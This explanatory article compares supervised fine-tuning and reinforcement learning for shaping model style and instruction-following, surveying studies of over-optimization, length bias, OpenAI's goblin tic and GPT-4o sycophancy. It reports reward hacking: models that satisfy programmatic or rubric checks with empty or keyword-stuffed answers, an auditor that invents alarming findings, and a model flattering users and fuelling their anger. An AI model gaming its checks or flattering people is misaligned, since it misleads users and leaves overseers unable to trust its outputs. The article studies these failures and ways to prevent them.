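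Correcting for length matters a lot here. With the small embedding model, SFT followed by RLSR beats RLSR alone by more than four points after the correction, but the raw win rates are almost identical. With the large embedding model, RLSR alone has a much higher raw win rate, helped by longer responses. On Tülu, the same Qwen model's responses were 38% shorter after RLSR with the small embedding model than after SFT. RLSR's length-controlled win rate was 16.43%, about double SFT's 8.28%, but its raw win rate was only 8.14%, against 6.74% for SFT. A developer who wants short, dry replies may be happy with that result, but it isn't clear that most users would find the responses twice as good.

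The last two columns come from Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a language model as judge. RLSR beat SFT on creative writing for all three models, both datasets and both embedding models. But most of the scores were below 5%, and on the Qwen model in the table RLSR won about two more comparisons in every hundred than SFT. RLSR won just as consistently on "style control", an overall quality score that corrects for the judge's bias toward features such as length and formatting. This score doesn't test whether a model can control its style.

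On IFEval, Zhou, Lu and colleagues' test of 25 verifiable instructions, RLSR alone did worse than SFT in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The worst case was Llama on Tülu, which scored 17.99% before any training, 58.39% after SFT and only 20.62% after RLSR with the small embedding model. The reward probably explains much of this, because adding a forbidden comma hardly changes the meaning of a response and so hardly changes the cosine similarity. RLSR might likewise teach the sarcastic assistant to name Canberra without teaching it the joke, since ordinary embedding models measure style poorly.

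RLSR was more dependable after SFT than on its own. On Tülu, SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT alone on IFEval by 4 to 13 points for all three models. It also had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than SFT alone in all six combinations, with or without the length correction. With the small embedding model, RLSR alone had a lower length-controlled win rate than SFT for Llama and the larger Qwen on Infinity.

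SFT lowered some general-knowledge scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama scored 65.40% before training, 57.01% after SFT on Tülu and 65.03% after RLSR with the small embedding model. Running RLSR after SFT raised the score only to 57.61%. After SFT, the smaller Qwen model lost about two points and the larger lost less than one. Whether SFT generally causes more forgetting is still debated, and Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher for SFT than for RLSR, which could account for some of the loss.

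RLSR also required the model to write 800,000 responses for each pass through the data. Wang and colleagues didn't give the SFT models a second round of SFT to match the combined method's extra training. Still, their results are better evidence for RL than InstructGPT's, because the RL models used no additional human labels.

### Training on constraints that a program can check

A program can also supply the reward directly. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took prompts from an SFT dataset and added up to six constraints to each, using IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. The model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, programs checked which constraints each response met, and GRPO reinforced the responses that met more of them.

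Training a model on IFEval's constraints should raise its IFEval score, so Pyatkin and colleagues built a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 constraints that don't appear in training. One requires two statements for every question in the response. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been trained with SFT and DPO.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
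| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, constraints on words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, constraints on sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5% | 21.3% |
| MMLU | 68.7% | 66.4% |

The skill transferred to new constraints, though the model still failed more than half of IFBench. Variety in the training data helped. Models trained on several constraints per prompt did better than those trained on one, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Training on the test range itself worked better, and training on a wider range that included it worked at least as well as that. So a developer who wants the model to respect any word limit should not train it only on "under 50 words".

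Pyatkin and colleagues then compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts, using the same programs. For DPO, five other models wrote the responses, and each pair had a response that met every constraint and another that failed at least one.

| Starting model | IFEval: DPO | IFEval: GRPO | IFBench: DPO | IFBench: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 76.9% | 85.8% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| After SFT and DPO | 79.7% | 89.7% | 29.3% | 30.6% |

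GRPO led DPO by nine or ten points on familiar constraints but by only one to three on new ones. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a lead of 1.3 points is about four prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues note that the checking programs could also have selected examples for SFT, but didn't test this. The comparison therefore shows an advantage for RL over DPO, but doesn't show whether RL beats SFT on responses that passed the same checks.

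We can expect RL to do well on such constraints. A word limit applies to the whole response, and so does RL's score, whereas an SFT example of 49 words doesn't show that the length mattered. Good examples are also hard to find. Of the five models that wrote responses for DPO, the best met every constraint on only 26% of prompts. A program can check any number of attempts with very little compute, whereas a model that judges whether an email sounds apologetic needs more compute and can be biased by a confident tone.

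Results from 2026 mostly fit this explanation. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), RL brought compliance with format, punctuation and length constraints close to the maximum, but made limited gains on constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in another language. Prompts with many constraints also remained hard. With five constraints, ordinary GRPO satisfied all of them about 12% of the time, and the paper's improved version about 20%. RL for instruction-following has also become part of general post-training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, includes a separate RL stage for it, with 14,000 prompts whose constraints Python code can check.

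### Obeying the constraint but not the request

The fall in Tülu's AlpacaEval score, from 33.5% to 21.3%, is a sign of reward hacking. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The user also requires the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", at least five uses of "interview", some highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and never mentioned the flowers.

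Released models can also pass a program's check with a poor answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model. When asked for an explanation, the model wrote an answer that three language-model judges scored an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Among the leading models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to write lower-quality answers.

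Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a constraint such as beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet would spoil almost anyone's summary. But the same study suggests that training causes much of the damage. After RL with program-checked rewards, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the model had learned to satisfy the constraints, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it had already satisfied them before training. The model's new way of responding had therefore spread to prompts where it brought no benefit.

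A stronger KL penalty didn't help much. In a small Qwen model, a penalty large enough to preserve quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, barely above the 22.2% it had before training. The researchers therefore developed a different remedy, CALIF, which relies on the fact that a string of keywords is a very unlikely answer to the request alone. It works as follows:

1. Before RL, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without.
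2. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the original model gives each answer when the prompt contains only the request. The answer written with the constraints sets a floor, and the other sets a ceiling.
3. During RL, a response that passes at least one check earns a bonus of 0.1 if its own log-probability is between the floor and the ceiling. Below the floor it keeps only the program's reward, and above the ceiling it gets nothing.

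The ceiling is needed because very predictable text can also be bad. When the researchers rewarded probability without a ceiling or floor, the small Qwen model wrote long, repetitive responses and its quality score roughly halved. The table shows averages across five versions of Qwen and Tülu models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality |
|---|---|---|
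| Before RL | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Program checks only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF keeps less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction but avoids the loss of quality. It also transferred better to three rubric-based benchmarks, improving on the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for program checks alone. It may be a poor choice for teaching a new tone, though. The original model would probably assign a low probability to a deadpan reply, for example, so the reply could fall below the floor and lose the bonus.

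Another remedy is to judge the whole response as well. When a response passed a check, Pyatkin and colleagues added a point if an ordinary reward model scored it above 7 and subtracted half a point if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but IFBench fell from 44.6% to 30%, close to where it had started. Peng and colleagues got better results by combining code with a language model that checked the soft constraints. Their model scored 84.5% on IFEval with both and 74.7% without the language model, even though IFEval contains only constraints that code can check. Without the code, it scored 76.2%.

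*LIFT* (2026) includes the request in the constraints. Most of its reward comes from checks on content, so a perfectly formatted document with no substance gets almost no reward. In the late parcel example, this would mean adding a check that the email gives the new delivery date. The email "Sorry sorry sorry" would then lose a quarter of its possible reward, or more if the date check had a higher weight.

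### Checklists for instructions that need judgement

A language model can write such checks for each prompt. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), small models wrote responses of varying quality to 130,000 real user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways a response to each instruction could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. For an email apologizing to a customer, the questions might include "Does the email accept responsibility?" and "Does it avoid blaming the customer?"

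Before training, the model wrote two responses to each prompt. The large Qwen scored each response on each question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could answer a question, they averaged its result with the language model's score. They then ran DPO on the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question. The method is called "reinforcement learning from checklist feedback", but the model wrote no new responses during training.

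The table compares this with other ways of choosing the better response, and with SFT on the large Qwen's own answers. Every method starts from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen, already post-trained. FollowBench and InFoBench test how well models follow detailed instructions, many of which need judgement, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test general usefulness.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
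|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 51.3 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 66.9 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 33.3 | 32.6 |
| DPO, Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 55.1 |
| DPO, ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 50.8 |
| DPO, large Qwen without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 | 51.0 |
| DPO, checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 54.6 |

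The checklist was the only method that improved every score. The same judge did much worse without one, so the checklist seems to matter, not just the size of the judge. But the paper's title overstates the result. The Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general usefulness, by more than four points on AlpacaEval. The checklist's gain on IFEval also depends on a lenient version of the score. On the strict version, it improved on the starting model by only 0.1 points.

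The starting model satisfied 87.3% of FollowBench's style instructions, compared with 90.7% after checklist training, 89.3% with ArmoRM and 85.3% after SFT. The percentages suggest about 150 style prompts, so the checklist model probably satisfied only five more than the starting model. It improved more on instructions that narrow the content of an answer, from 60.0% to 66.4%.

When the researchers started from the base Qwen, which had no post-training, SFT on ordinary chat conversations beat the checklist method on FollowBench, 55.8% to 51.7%. Like Llama's poor IFEval scores with RLSR, this result suggests that a model needs to learn how to answer requests before judgements of its answers can help much.

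More recent work has used checklists and rubrics to score responses that the model generates during training. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to check rubrics and reports that using it as the reward improved instruction-following significantly. *Autorubric* (2026) used a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score responses to about 320 prompts from the AdvancedIF benchmark. Scores improved or stayed level on eight of the nine instruction types in IFEval, with the largest gain, 4.5 points, in punctuation. The average reward peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested the choice of prompts separately from the choice of reward. Open-ended responses improved only with a reward model, and when a program supplied the reward, improvement levelled off regardless of the prompts.

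Models can also learn to game checklists, mostly by exploiting a lenient judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to judge its answers against a checklist. Three leading models then rechecked the results. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, 39% of the newly earned credits on medical questions were wrong early in training, and 65% were wrong by the end. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

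The most common error, about a third of the total, was giving credit when a response met only part of a multi-part criterion. A checker might pass an email on "apologizes and offers a refund" when it only apologizes, so splitting this into two criteria is safer.

Better checking didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Even with the strong checker, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to rubrics that mostly reward responses for including things. A model trained on such a rubric could easily write an apology that expresses regret, accepts responsibility, explains the problem, offers a refund and promises to do better, even if the customer only wanted to know when the parcel would arrive.

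## Why does a rewarded style become exaggerated or spread?

A judge of style mostly learns from examples in which more of the style is better, and few of them show the style being overused. RL can therefore train a policy to use more of the style than readers want. It can also make incidental habits more common if they appear in responses that score well.

### True quality rises, then falls

Researchers use the term over-optimization when the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or drops. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then optimized policies against it to different degrees and asked people to judge the results. People preferred the summaries produced after a little optimization. With more, the reward model predicted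 further gains but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. One heavily optimized policy produced a string of misspelled slang ending in "pls" as its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who kept putting off gymnastics.

Human ratings were too expensive to map this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and judged the policy's responses during training. The gold model then scored the trained policy to show how much of the improvement was real by the gold model's standard.

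Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best of n responses: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. In both formulas, a determines the early gains and b determines how soon they turn into losses. The best place to stop is the peak, where the slope is zero. For best of n, this is halfway to the value of d at which the gain has disappeared. For RL it is 37% of the way, so the decline is longer than the climb. The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The best-of-n formula passed a harder test, since Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 responses and it then predicted the results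 for up to 60,000.

Larger judges and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gave no protection, since its gold score improved less with training than a smaller policy's and peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

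Random noise in the judge's scores can't fully explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then half of any gain in the score is real and half is luck. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise slows improvement but never reverses it.

One likely cause is that the policy starts to write responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. If the sarcasm developer's preference pairs show only that one dry remark is better than none, they provide no evidence about replies with five. The reward model may extend the trend and add as much reward for the fifth remark as for the first. Early in training this error does no harm, because the policy almost never makes five dry remarks in one reply.

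More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more gain and risks a loss. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 50,000 would therefore justify only 27% more divergence and raise the achievable gain by about 13%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, although they tested it by selecting or reweighting sampled responses and not by running RL.

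DPO has the same weakness, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that it rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. The RL formula also fitted the results for DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

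### Longer answers and heavier formatting

Length is the most familiar exaggerated style. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the online RLHF Book, Lambert uses "chattiness" for the growing length of responses under preference training, along with heavy formatting, emojis and bulleted lists. He says responses grow longer because training fits the model to the average labeler, and average users often like longer, complete answers. Such answers can look more thorough or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly.

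The appendix prints answers from two versions of Tülu 3 70B to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" After SFT, the model writes four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, it writes two such paragraphs and then thirteen list items under bold labels, including robotics, game playing and recommendation systems. The list appeared even though the DPO stage included a correction for length. Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar. One pair of answers proves little, but it shows how a model's answers can become more elaborate without adding much information.

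Some readers do want longer answers, so it is hard to say how much of this counts as over-optimization. According to Lambert, the responses of Starling Beta, a 2024 model, grew longer under PPO in a way that helped its human raters. The model rose ten places on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Many other models of that period improved greatly on automatic chat benchmarks without a matching gain on Arena. Longer responses aren't inevitable, though. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models did very well on Arena while being more succinct than their rivals, and Lambert attributes their success to a more fun personality.

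The sarcastic assistant's replies can get longer as they get more sarcastic. A longer reply has room for more jokes, so a judge that counts jokes will favour it even if nobody meant to reward length.

### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models, including those in ChatGPT, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces most of the habit to a reward for style.

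In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed at the time.

The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt included instructions to be an enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

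The system prompt could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins without special training. But the word had become more common with successive releases, which suggested that training also contributed. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses generated during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

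OpenAI then tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Although the reward applied only when the prompt was present, mentions increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it as with it.

OpenAI inferred from these measurements that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the rest of the model. The parallel rise supports this well, but direct proof would have required a second model trained without the Nerdy reward. The published account doesn't include one, or the size of the difference in scores.

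The audit also doesn't show which feature of the responses raised their scores. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The judge might have overrated the word itself, or it might have correctly scored the playfulness of responses that also mentioned goblins. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in each response, changing nothing else, and scoring the responses again.

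OpenAI also infers that the habit passed from one model to the next through SFT data. Developers reuse responses that a model wrote during RL as examples for later SFT. If rewarded responses contain a tic, the tic becomes more common in new responses, some of which are then used to train the next model, so it starts out with the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data did find many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

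GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This fits the explanation that SFT passed the habit on. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed directly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late to affect GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex found the same frequent mentions of goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them.

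### Why unrewarded habits spread

A habit can become more common without the judge paying any attention to it. This follows from the formula for the RL optimum, in which each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. As β falls, the share of responses with a given trait changes at this rate:

change in share per unit of 1/β = share × (1 − share) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

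Only the last factor can be negative, so the trait spreads whenever responses with it score higher on average than responses without it, for whatever reason.

Suppose half of the assistant's replies are sarcastic and score 0.80, while the other half are plain and score 0.40. "Oh, brilliant" appears in 30% of the sarcastic replies and 2% of the plain ones, or 16% overall. The middle column of this table shows the percentage of replies that contain the phrase when the judge ignores it. The last column shows the percentage when the judge slightly overrates the phrase, adding 0.02 to the score of any reply that contains it.

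| Policy | Judge ignores the phrase | Judge adds 0.02 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 16% | 16% |
| RL optimum, β = 0.2 | 27% | 29% |
| RL optimum, β = 0.02 | 30% | 54% |
| RL optimum, β = 0.005 | 30% | 96% |

If the phrase merely accompanies sarcasm, it levels off at 30% once every reply is sarcastic, but it keeps spreading until it dominates if the judge overrates it even slightly. At β = 0.2, a developer could hardly tell the two cases apart. Comparing the scores of sarcastic replies with and without the phrase would distinguish them early.

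Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make such explanations quantitative. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It focuses mainly on misaligned traits, but the same question applies to verbal tics. One likely pressure comes from how many kinds of prompt a tic fits, since each kind gives training another chance to reinforce it. A joke about ring roads can earn reward only on complaints about traffic, but "Oh, brilliant" can also earn it on complaints about spreadsheets or burnt lasagne.

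A trait can also spread to prompts where it was never rewarded, as the goblins did, because the same weights produce the responses to all prompts. OpenAI saw nearly equal relative rises with and without the Nerdy prompt, which we would expect if training had added about the same amount to the log-probability of "goblin" in both cases. That would multiply the word's frequency by the same factor, so if it went from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, it would go from 0.01% to 0.03% of other responses. The second rise is much smaller in absolute terms, but ChatGPT gave 39 ordinary responses for every Nerdy one.

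Anthropic's persona selection model offers another possible explanation for why a style spreads. It treats a language model as an author who can write many characters, one of which is the assistant. On this view, training on one trait may make a whole character more likely, including traits that nobody mentioned. Rewarding sarcasm, for example, might favour a character who is also bored, superior or reluctant to help. Because this is only a mental model, it can suggest side effects for developers to test for, but it can't reliably predict them.

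Predicting these side effects is difficult. A research group used SFT to increase or decrease each of 24 behavioural tendencies, measured how all the others changed, and then invited outsiders to forecast the results. megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* that the best outside entry had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects, or 0.28 if blank predictions count as forecasts of no effect. The highest possible score was about 0.85. These side effects came from SFT, so RL isn't the only method that changes untargeted traits.

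### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had a more serious problem with a style that users rewarded. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

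The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

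Adding a useful signal to the reward can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one if that signal gets too much weight. Suppose, using invented scores, that the primary judge gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The two replies tie at 40%, and the flattering one wins at any higher weight.

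OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to launch the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Like the new reward, the user trials measured whether people liked a reply at the time, not whether it helped them.

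OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

Warmth is the style most prone to this failure. Users may give a thumbs-up when a model goes from sympathy ("that sounds stressful") to agreement ("you're right to be furious with her"), and a judge that scores only tone may count both as warm.

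### A reward with no criteria

In the cases above, the judge had a target and got part of it wrong. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gave the judge no target. A small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what to value. GRPO then reinforced the higher-rated answers in each group of sixteen.

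In half of the 60 runs, the follow-up question included a statement that the model was being trained and could shape itself. In the other half, it only asked for a grade. The rating earned reward only for being a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to rate itself generously. But it was already generous before training. When Zhong asked for grades at that stage, 71 of 248 replies named a single number, and 42 of those were 9.

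All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each resulting model behaved differently. In one run, the model wrote as a loyal Party member. In others, it declared love for the universe, claimed human-like feelings or wrote hyphenated nonsense. In another, it included praise for its answers in the answers themselves, calling one a "complete and well-structured draft" worth "a full Band 10/10". The original model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, while trained versions claimed identities ranging from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

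A plausible explanation is that training amplified chance differences. If a few blissful answers happened to get high ratings early on, training made such answers more likely and also changed the model that rated later answers. There was no fixed standard to keep the ratings from drifting. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and didn't test the design choices separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed judge with an equally empty brief would have produced such variety. Many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious hard to interpret.

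Using only "reward good humour" as a rubric is fairly close to asking a model to grade itself with no criteria, so the sarcasm developer has reason to compare several runs. If the first produces deadpan replies and the second produces puns, the judge's instructions don't specify the kind of humour closely enough, and it is being left to chance.

### Limiting the exaggeration

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but it is less effective than its reputation suggests. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the training judge at a given KL divergence, with no measurable improvement in the gold score. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings, but the earlier calculation with three replies to a traffic complaint also showed that β limits how much the judge's mistake can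 affect the policy without correcting the mistake itself.

If the penalty is a way of stopping early, the developer still has to know when to stop, and can't tell that from the training reward. Saving versions throughout training and having people compare them is more reliable. Lambert notes that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, preferred a final version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning to the versions that scored best on chat benchmarks judged by language models. A developer training a model to be sarcastic could likewise pick the version that readers find dry and kind, even if a later one scores higher.

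Length control works well in evaluations such as AlpacaEval and WildBench but is less dependable in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but didn't prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse. It also found that smaller models, and those held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Blocking one simple feature may only lead the model to another, as with the lists in the length-controlled Tülu answer. If the developer wants replies of three sentences, a program that counts sentences specifies this more clearly than a discount for length.

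Having the judge compare responses instead of scoring each one separately can help more. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to fool. *Writing-RL* also got better results from comparisons than from separate ratings.

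But comparison alone was not enough. Rosu and Wang also had to train the auditor on models with nothing wrong with them, because otherwise it raised too many false alarms. In the best version, these models made up half of the training, and the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. Training for a sarcastic assistant can likewise include many prompts for which sarcasm is wrong, such as a bereavement or a frightened question about a lump, and give the highest reward to the plain, kind reply. The assistant is then rewarded for restraint, which can't happen if the judge sees only prompts that suit sarcasm, such as boasts or complaints about traffic jams.

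Fresh human judgements should help in principle, because they let developers train the reward model on what the policy writes now. If replies now contain five jokes each, readers can say that two were enough. Aouad and colleagues' logarithmic bound assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without any information about their quality, so developers who label the policy's newest excesses may gain more from each comparison than the bound implies. The direct evidence on style is less encouraging, since fresh judgements brought no gain in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with happy and vivid fiction. However, the continuations in those experiments were only 24 tokens long, which left little room for exaggeration.

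An audit of word frequency takes very little compute and could have detected the goblins sooner. The developer has the model answer a few thousand prompts before and after RL, then lists the words, openings and closing phrases whose frequency has risen most. For each item on the list, the developer compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt that do and don't contain it, as OpenAI did. A large gap suggests either that the judge is faulty or that the item tends to accompany the target style. Rewriting the phrase and rescoring the response helps to tell which.

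Detecting a rare habit requires a large sample of responses. In a study of inherited traits, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), none of the original model's 300 responses contained the trait, but this established only that its rate was below 1.3%, with 95% confidence. A check of that size would miss a tic that appears in one response in 500 more often than not, and a popular assistant would still repeat that tic thousands of times a day. Word counts also miss habits with no fixed wording, such as always guessing how the user feels. Rosu and Wang had a language model summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts and then grouped similar summaries. The same technique could show, for example, that a third of an assistant's replies now end with a joke at the user's expense.

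A habit is harder to remove than to prevent. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examined unwanted traits, including confusion about the date, in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT. Filtering the SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly, and much of the problem came from the "teacher" model that had written the responses. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed the date confusion, while dropping the prompts did not. OpenAI's filter for creature words had an easier task because a program can search for "goblin". The playful manner that produced the goblins is more diffuse, and it could lead a model to mention raccoons instead.

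*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed a trait down three lines of models, in which each model was trained on the outputs of the one before. The share of responses showing the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth, mostly in the early generations. A probe of the models' internal activations showed that the trait had faded less inside the models than in their responses. A habit may therefore survive many rounds of copying without reward, but in this experiment copying alone weakened it. The goblins became more common, which suggests that something was still selecting for them.

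The main difference in how the two methods exaggerate a style is that RL searches for whatever a judge overrates, while SFT by itself does not. SFT copies the tics in its examples at about the rate they appear there, and the developer can reduce them by editing the dataset. But if the developer fills that dataset with the top-scoring responses from an RL run, SFT will also copy the tics that RL exaggerated.

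## Which method generalises better, forgets less and keeps more variety?

Models trained with RL after SFT have often handled new situations better than models trained with SFT alone, but much of that advantage disappears when the SFT examples are varied and plentiful. The evidence that RL causes less forgetting is stronger. Both methods can reduce variety, and how much depends on the examples and the reward. Most experiments on generalisation and forgetting used tasks with right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about tone.

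### The claim that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In the first task, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that makes 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and with relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

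SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained with some SFT, and used equal compute. The table shows scores under the new rules, as the percentage of card problems solved or of navigation steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
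| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
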